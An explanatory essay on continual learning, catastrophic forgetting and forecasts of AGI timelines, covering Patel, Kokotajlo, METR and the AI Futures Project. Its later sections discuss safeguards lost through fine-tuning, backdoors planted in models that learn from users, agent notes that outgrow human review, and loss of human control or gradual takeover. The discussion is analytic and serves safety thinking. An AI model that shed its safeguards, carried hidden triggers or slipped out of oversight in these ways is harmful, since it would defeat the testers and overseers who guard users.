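The value of s also depends on whether AI can help find the solution. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, raised this in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) site. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028 and called this their only serious disagreement. Patel thought AGI had to wait for lasting learning, but Kokotajlo expected AI without it to take over coding and then AI research, and to help invent it. An advance that seemed due in 2032 would then arrive within the year.

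### Predictions about learning on the job

Patel's date was partly a guess based on past progress. OpenAI had released GPT-1 only seven years before his essay, so another seven years seemed long enough to find a method. He also gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. Both dates are still in the future.

He thought the yearly chance of AGI would drop sharply after 2030. Developers had been increasing the computation used for their best models more than fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold every five years, and he didn't think the supply of chips, power and money could sustain that growth. If he is right, a barrier that remains in 2030 could last much longer, because progress would then depend mostly on new ideas.

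In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel predicted that continual learning would improve gradually and reach human level in perhaps another 5 to 10 years. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He expected AI labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress.

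That has held up fairly well. Google Research presented its sleep framework in October as a way for language models to learn continually, and several companies released tools that tidy an agent's notes between sessions. But the Google work was research on small models, and the tools don't change the model's weights.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic. According to Transformer, he said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "another of those problems that is not as difficult as it seems". The remark included no deadline or standard of success, so nothing that happened in 2026 could have proved it wrong. Agents' progress with notes loosely fits the remark, but the trouble researchers had in getting models to train on their own experience, without a stronger model to imitate, does not.

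Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made a riskier prediction, that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". With less than four weeks of the year left, this looks wrong on any ordinary reading. In August, Patel was still describing continual learning as a future development, and in late November he complained that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". Douglas could point to the newest models, which improve with practice at a board game almost as much as people do. That would satisfy somebody who only wanted agents to keep useful notes, but not somebody who wanted them to do an employee's job.

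Kokotajlo's prediction will soon be easier to check. According to his comment, AI 2027 depicts developers adding a round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. The scenario has a clumsy version in early 2027 and a better one by midyear.

### Forecasts that leave continual learning out

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, moved its forecasts much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months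 earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Their biggest reason was METR's study of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on a combined index of many tests. From October 2025 they gained about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as much, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions.

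METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI, and stressed how uncertain this was. Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7, which is about what METR's figures imply:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The same calculation with METR's lowest estimate gives 1.08, which would be unremarkable. METR also concluded that faster growth in training computation could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence.

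Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from the speed-up to a date:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in research taste (judgment about what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending the extra speed-up from each further gain on a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
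| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

These methods don't extrapolate progress in continual learning. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) discussed basing the forecast date for automated coding on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue, but not on continual learning.

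Forgetting still affects the forecasts indirectly. If AI is less useful to Anthropic's researchers because it forgets a project between sessions, the measured speed-up already reflects this, but extending the trend is risky. Suppose 20% of research work requires lasting knowledge that AI can't keep, and AI does the other 80% ten times as fast. The work then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. However good AI becomes at the 80%, the overall speed-up can't exceed 5 times. The trend would flatten before AI could replace researchers altogether, but by then research, including research on continual learning, would be going more than three times as fast.

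METR's index may also overstate AI's abilities, because most of its tests have clear goals and checkable results. Lacking long-term memory hurts AI least on such tasks.

Patel used to find this argument absurd. In December 2025 he compared it to the joke about a shopkeeper who loses money on every sale but says he makes it up in volume. He thought it "super implausible" that AI without a child's ability to learn would find the algorithm for AGI after researchers had failed for decades.

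Less than a year later, Patel had largely accepted it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. Since an expert editor learns on the job, his new forecast also implies that AI will learn on the job by 2030, two years earlier than he had previously predicted.

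In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than people at almost everything. But he now thinks that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Improvements found this way are often general. Researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also works well for many other tasks. If AI can make such improvements quickly, Patel expects as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

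So Patel still holds something close to premise 1 but no longer thinks it delays AGI by much. The barrier now supports a late date only if it blocks AI research as well as podcast editing, and it is unclear whether it does. Mathematics is good evidence that a model can do important work without learning on the job. But none of the models Epoch AI tested in November met its standard for an employee, and Epoch's work, like AI research, includes designing tests and interpreting results.

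Other forecasters moved less or not at all. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at engineering large computing systems in a few years. Lambert expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

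These dates can change quickly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons measure different things, but a forecast that changes this much in a year is a poor basis for a plan that works only if the date is right.

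### Waiting for a new paradigm

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that even if no workaround for catastrophic forgetting succeeds and AGI needs a new kind of learning system, that wouldn't put AGI far away.

He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years should last about t more. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects to wait 16. These are medians, and a common form of the rule gives the rest of the distribution:

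chance of waiting longer than x years = t ÷ (t + x)

With t = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9 ÷ 12 = 75%, so the chance that the advance comes within three years is 25%. With t = 16, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander therefore thinks that even people who believe AGI requires a new paradigm should allow a 25% chance that the paradigm arrives within three to five years.

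The weakness of this method is that the forecast depends on what is being timed. McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, so by 2026 the problem had been unsolved for 37 years. From that starting date, the same formula gives a median of 37 more years and a 25% chance of a solution within about 12. Neither starting date is obviously the right one, so the formula can't support much confidence in either forecast.

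Alexander's other reasons are better. The field has far more researchers than it had in 1989, and AI may soon add to them. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into building bigger models, and the computers needed for a new design already exist. He also argues that leading laboratories won't risk much on new paradigms while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would try the proposals they already have. The fact that no one has found a solution yet is therefore weaker evidence that one is hard to find.

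A commenter on Astral Codex Ten gives a practical reason for the same neglect. A company whose copy of a model had learned on the job would have to start over whenever the developer released a better model, which now happens every few months. Another reader cites the researcher Steven Byrnes, who doesn't believe the later training of a language model can be turned into real continual learning. If he is right, developers would need to train a different kind of system from the start, which would make the wait longer but not necessarily very long.

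In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

### Safety tests and models that keep changing

A lasting barrier would give people more time to make AI safe. It would also preserve a benefit of frozen weights, which is that testers examine the same model the public uses. Users can't change its weights, and any flaw testers find is in every copy. Patel points out in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that almost all current alignment methods, which aim to make AI behave as intended, are for models with frozen weights.

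At Davos in January 2026, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that if a model keeps learning after its release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. She said that students of machine learning are taught that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin". Epoch AI made the related point in July that a model able to learn unfamiliar tasks could acquire a dangerous ability after release, which would make that ability harder for testers to rule out beforehand.

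A model could also lose a safeguard that it had during testing. This would be the most harmful form of catastrophic forgetting, and Zheng and colleagues caused it in Llama 2 with only ten examples.

Preventing catastrophic forgetting would help models keep their safeguards, but it would also make harmful behaviour they learn more persistent. Patel asks how developers would stop someone from planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) in a model that learns from all its users. A network that never overwrote anything it learned would also keep the backdoor.

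Patel suggests that governments inspect developers every month or quarter instead of concentrating on the moment before release. A model that updated daily would go through about 90 versions between quarterly inspections, so developers would also have to test each version automatically and keep old versions in case they need to restore one. Patel thinks the prospect of such models makes it unwise to settle safety rules now. That prospect is a good reason not to write rules that require testing a model only once, but a much weaker reason to do without tests before release, which still make sense for the frozen models that companies sell today.

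Freezing a model's weights does not fully fix its behavior, because the notes it keeps already change what it does. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning than when the model kept only its own notes. A tester who tried only the notes would have badly underestimated the model. Similarly, an agent that improves with practice may do something on its tenth attempt that testers did not see on its first.

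An agent's notes are easier to check and correct than its weights, but this helps only if someone reads them, and an agent that fills hundreds of files will soon write more than people are willing to read.

### Copies that pool what they learn

In Patel's most dramatic scenario, models overcome this barrier and their copies combine what they learn at work, whereas people can pass on only a little of what they learn. A thousand copies would gain about four working years of experience in a day (1,000 days ÷ 250 working days a year). If they worked in different jobs, one model would in effect be learning all of them. Patel wrote in June 2025 that such a system might quickly become a superintelligence without further improvement in its algorithms.

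In December he described how this might work, following a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs, then bring what they had learned back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches.

Overwriting would matter most when developers merge what many separately trained copies have learned into one central model. For example, one client might want customers to hear about exchanges before refunds, while another wants the reverse. Training the central model on one policy and then the other could make it forget the first, while training it on a mixture could teach it a compromise that suits neither client. The model would have to learn which lessons are general and apply the others only to the right client. Patel accepts that merging many copies may be harder than updating one, though he expects developers to manage it eventually.

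He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would rarely see anything new. A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that many jobs have a long tail of rare situations, which an AI often has to handle to replace a person rather than assist one. If so, the later copies would still be useful, because some copy has to encounter those situations. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented below the June essay that growth might be slower if learning efficiently from little data required a lot of computation.

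Patel has changed his mind about how pooling would affect competition. In December 2025 he doubted that the first company to make progress would dominate the market, since rivals would see how the feature worked and copy it. By August 2026 he expected a lead to grow, because the best model would attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. Rivals could copy the method quickly and still fall further behind because they lack the leader's accumulated experience.

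If models learned mainly from their users, the worst effect on safety might be that developers would have a new reason to shorten testing just as the tests became harder to do well. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. Patel points out that a model that learned mainly from users would lose four months of learning during such a delay, and a rival that released a weaker model sooner could catch up.

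Sharing one set of weights among many users also saves money. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs to handle more than 2,400 requests at once to use its hardware efficiently. Someone with a private set of weights might pay over a hundred times as much for each request, so only large organisations could easily afford their own. Those private versions would become less alike over time, so a safety test of one would reveal less about the others.

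### How much reassurance the barrier offers

Patel expected plenty of warning before anyone solved continual learning, because companies have an incentive to quickly release even broken early versions of new features. The Mythos example also weakens this argument. A company that keeps a model to itself for four months could let it learn from the company's engineers during that time, and outsiders might not know until the release.

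The barrier also protects only against dangers that require lasting learning. Breaking into a computer network or explaining how to make a weapon can take a single session, and a frozen model that can do these things at release can still do them later. Loss of human control may not require lasting learning, if Patel and Kokotajlo are right that AI can speed up AI research before it can learn this way.

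Catastrophic forgetting offers more protection against AI that gradually takes over the running of organisations. Agents would have to learn how each organisation works and keep improving for months, which no test has yet shown them doing. People who worry mainly about this risk have some reason to expect it to develop more slowly, with many half-competent AI employees appearing before any fully competent ones.

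The delay is useful only if people use it. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes there will be no superintelligence in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case the crucial events come later. Developers could use the delay to test agents that have months of saved notes, while the agents' memories are still text that a person can read.
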